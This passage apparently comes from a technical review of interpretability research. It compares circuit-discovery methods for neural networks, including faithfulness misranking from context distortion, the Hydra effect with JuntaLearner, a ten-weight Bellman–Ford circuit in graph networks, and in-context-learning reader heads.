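A circuit's score also depends on how strictly it is tested. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only those ACDC had chosen. Tests of neuron lists are usually this loose, since a neuron left running keeps all its outgoing connections. A high score for a list is therefore weak evidence of which connections the model needs.

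The practical remedy is to repeat the search and keep what appears in most runs, which multiplies the compute required. The full set of extractions took about 736 GPU-hours on models much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers usually choose the circuit with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this can be the wrong choice. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit gives the parts inside it inputs they would not normally get, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion.

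For example, suppose circuit X contains a neuron that multiplies its signal by an input from outside the circuit, and that this input is normally close to 1. Circuit Y computes the answer more crudely, without that input. If the experimenter replaces outside signals with zeros, X outputs nothing and Y scores higher. If the experimenter instead replaces them with signals from other prompts, the input stays close to 1 and X may reproduce the model's answers better than Y.

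The researchers compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither benefited from containing more of the model. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the full model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always replacing signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts. For the greater-than task, any year after the starting one counted as correct. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often.

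They first made the pairs by hand, swapping components in and out of circuits from earlier research. Some of these pairs were misranked even though no search was involved. They then ran four automatic methods 30 times each on every task. The table covers the four tasks in pretrained language models: indirect object identification, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms. Each cell gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked, then the average loss in agreement among those pairs, in percentage points. Edge-SP learns a mask over edges.

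| Method | Replacing with values from other prompts | Replacing with averages | Replacing with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, applies only to misranked pairs of Edge-SP circuits when activations are replaced with zeros. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the ordinary procedure, the average losses were below two points. Two points correspond to about two of the 100 test prompts, so many of these misrankings involve circuits that are nearly equally good.

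Some disagreement also arises because a circuit's divergence from the full model doesn't measure whether its answer is right. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.002 but the wrong answer, while one that gives 0.90 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.47 and the right answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also tried the logit difference and the probability difference, and all three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%. The loss was at least five points in only 144 of those, so serious errors that all three scores missed were fairly rare.

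To test whether context distortion causes the errors, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point and an error that appeared in both sets of prompts. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full model. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore the signals at about 5% of the places that receive them. Because the search could try up to 50 sets for each pair, the result shows that context can decide a ranking, but not how often it does.

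Nobody has repeated this experiment with neurons, but several neuron studies use the replacements that did worse in it. Arora and colleagues set neurons outside the circuit to their averages, and Feucht and colleagues set them to zero. A small difference in faithfulness between two groups of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the more faithful group is the one the model uses. Pruned circuits can also follow a different rule from the full model, a related problem raised in the dispute over weight-sparse circuits.

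### Sufficient but unnecessary

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly even if the model can do without it, because other parts may take over when it is removed, as backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how badly this distorts estimates of each head's importance. Patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, while patching the backup heads had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked more important than the heads they replace. When the researchers held some of the later heads at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

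Their score for necessity, which they call kill, is

kill = (Y − Y_circuit) / (Y − Y_all).

Here Y is the model's normal logit difference, Y_circuit is the difference after patching the circuit with values from an altered prompt, and Y_all is the difference after patching every candidate component. Suppose these are 4, 3 and −2. Kill is then (4 − 3) / (4 + 2), or 0.17, so the circuit is mostly unnecessary. If the circuit alone gives a logit difference of 3.4, its faithfulness is (3.4 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.9, so it is also sufficient. Kill is 1 minus the completeness score that Arora and colleagues use for neurons, except that the two measures remove units differently.

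A circuit may get a high kill score only because it contains parts that every task needs. A second score, net, therefore subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. If a circuit's kill score is 0.8 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 on four others, the average for the others is 0.1 and net is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The search method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads instead of single heads:

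1. Give every head an adjustable score, which sets how likely the search is to pick it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each whole set, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
3. Raise the scores of heads that belong to damaging sets, using gradients.
4. Start with large sets and shrink them as training continues.
5. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training.

A large set can contain both a head and its backups, so patching the whole set can reveal an effect that patching either alone would not. Testing smaller sets afterwards helps to separate the members. The search can also hold later heads at their normal values. This stops a normally inactive backup from taking over, but it doesn't help with an OR gate whose two neurons always fire together, because the second neuron, held at its normal value, is enough to preserve the answer.

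The number of runs JuntaLearner needs depends on the training steps, sets and prompts, whereas patching heads one at a time takes more runs as the number of heads grows. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching.

The next table shows scores averaged over three models and five tasks, with extra weight on small circuits. The best possible score is 1.

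| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Choosing the best JuntaLearner setting separately for each task and score raised its results to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but that comparison favours the method. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did hardly better than patching heads one at a time, although patching does not account for interactions between heads. Holding all later heads fixed during the search lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the net score on Qwen3. The clearest benefit came from starting with large sets of heads.

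Matryoshka attribution nearly matched JuntaLearner on faithfulness but not on kill, as one would expect from their training. Matryoshka attribution is trained by patching everything outside the circuit, which rewards sufficiency, whereas JuntaLearner is trained by patching the circuit itself. The group a search returns therefore depends partly on which of these it patches in training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked mainly with attention heads and didn't test single neurons. A search whose compute doesn't grow with the number of candidates would be attractive for 459,000 neurons, although it would probably need more training steps to separate so many.

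### Ten weights for shortest paths

In a model trained to be sparse, a search can sometimes recover exactly the group that theory predicts. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, searched for neuron circuits in graph neural networks. These models store a list of numbers for every point on a map-like graph and update it from the lists of neighbouring points. One of the networks had learned to find the shortest distance from a starting point. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating

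d_v ← min (d_u + w_uv),

where the minimum runs over the neighbours *u* of point *v*, d_u is the best distance found so far to *u*, and w_uv is the length of the link between them. If two neighbours are at distances 4 and 7, with links of length 5 and 1, the new distance is the smaller of 9 and 8.

Nerem et al. had proved that a suitably designed network of this kind must learn Bellman–Ford if training penalises large weights, and predicted that its smallest circuit would have ten parameters. He et al. scored the network's 18,240 edges with attribution patching and with integrated gradients, then assembled complete paths from input to output. Both methods recovered the predicted circuit. On its own, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error rose to about 21,871.

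Here it is reasonable to speak of "the" circuit, because the group is necessary, sufficient and matches the theoretical prediction. This is due mostly to the training, not the search method, since simply ranking the edges by the size of their weights found the same ten. The network generalised after about 1,000 rounds of training, using a larger circuit. The penalty then shrank this circuit until the small one could work alone at about round 3,000. A search at round 1,000 would have returned a different but equally genuine group.

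A second experiment shows that two concepts can share one group. The researchers trained a network to predict both the shortest distance and whether a point is reachable at all. The circuit for both tasks had 11 edges. The network had no separate procedure for reachability, and instead computed

2.65 − 0.29 × (internal distance),

which is positive when the internal distance is below about 9. Anyone who labelled these neurons "reachability" would have described their effect correctly and missed what they compute.

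He and colleagues found useful circuits in a less sparse network with 99,712 edges, trained on seven tasks, but they had no prediction to check the circuits against. The circuits for related tasks overlapped strongly.

### Ninety heads for learning from examples

Ordinary language models can be far less concentrated. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models with three to four billion parameters learn a rule from examples in the prompt. The prompt contains up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, followed by a new, unlabelled sentence. At each label's position, the model stores the label and the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads attend to positions whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. Other heads, which Gao and Gao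 call brakes, counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

Qwen3-4B has about 90 readers. Gao and Gao measure the model's preference by its margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1.3 means that the right label is about 3.7 times as likely. Removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3. When the new sentence changed class, 46 heads accounted for 80% of the direct change in the margin.

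To test sufficiency, the researchers kept a chosen set of heads running at the last position and replaced the output of all the others there. With 79 heads kept and one kind of invented label, the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67, while a random set of similar size gave about 0.16. With 189 of the model's 1,152 heads kept, the margin rose to 2.40, about twice the normal value, partly because the test had removed heads that normally reduce it. The larger set is therefore sufficient for the task but doesn't reproduce the model's usual confidence.

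The choice of replacement values mattered here too. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text instead of values from similar prompts, an early version of the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all.

To test whether the 20 readers only strengthen the same signal, the researchers removed 17 of them, which lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers must therefore carry information that these three lack.

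Gao and Gao didn't test whether each head becomes necessary once others are removed, so some of the 189 may be dispensable. They also studied attention heads, and neurons may behave differently. Addition in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, depends mainly on 28 neurons in one layer. Still, their results show that ranking heads by their individual effects can mislead. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head in the layers they examined changed the margin by at most 0.12, but removing 24 of the brakes together raised it by 1.90, and removing 20 readers lowered it by 0.56.
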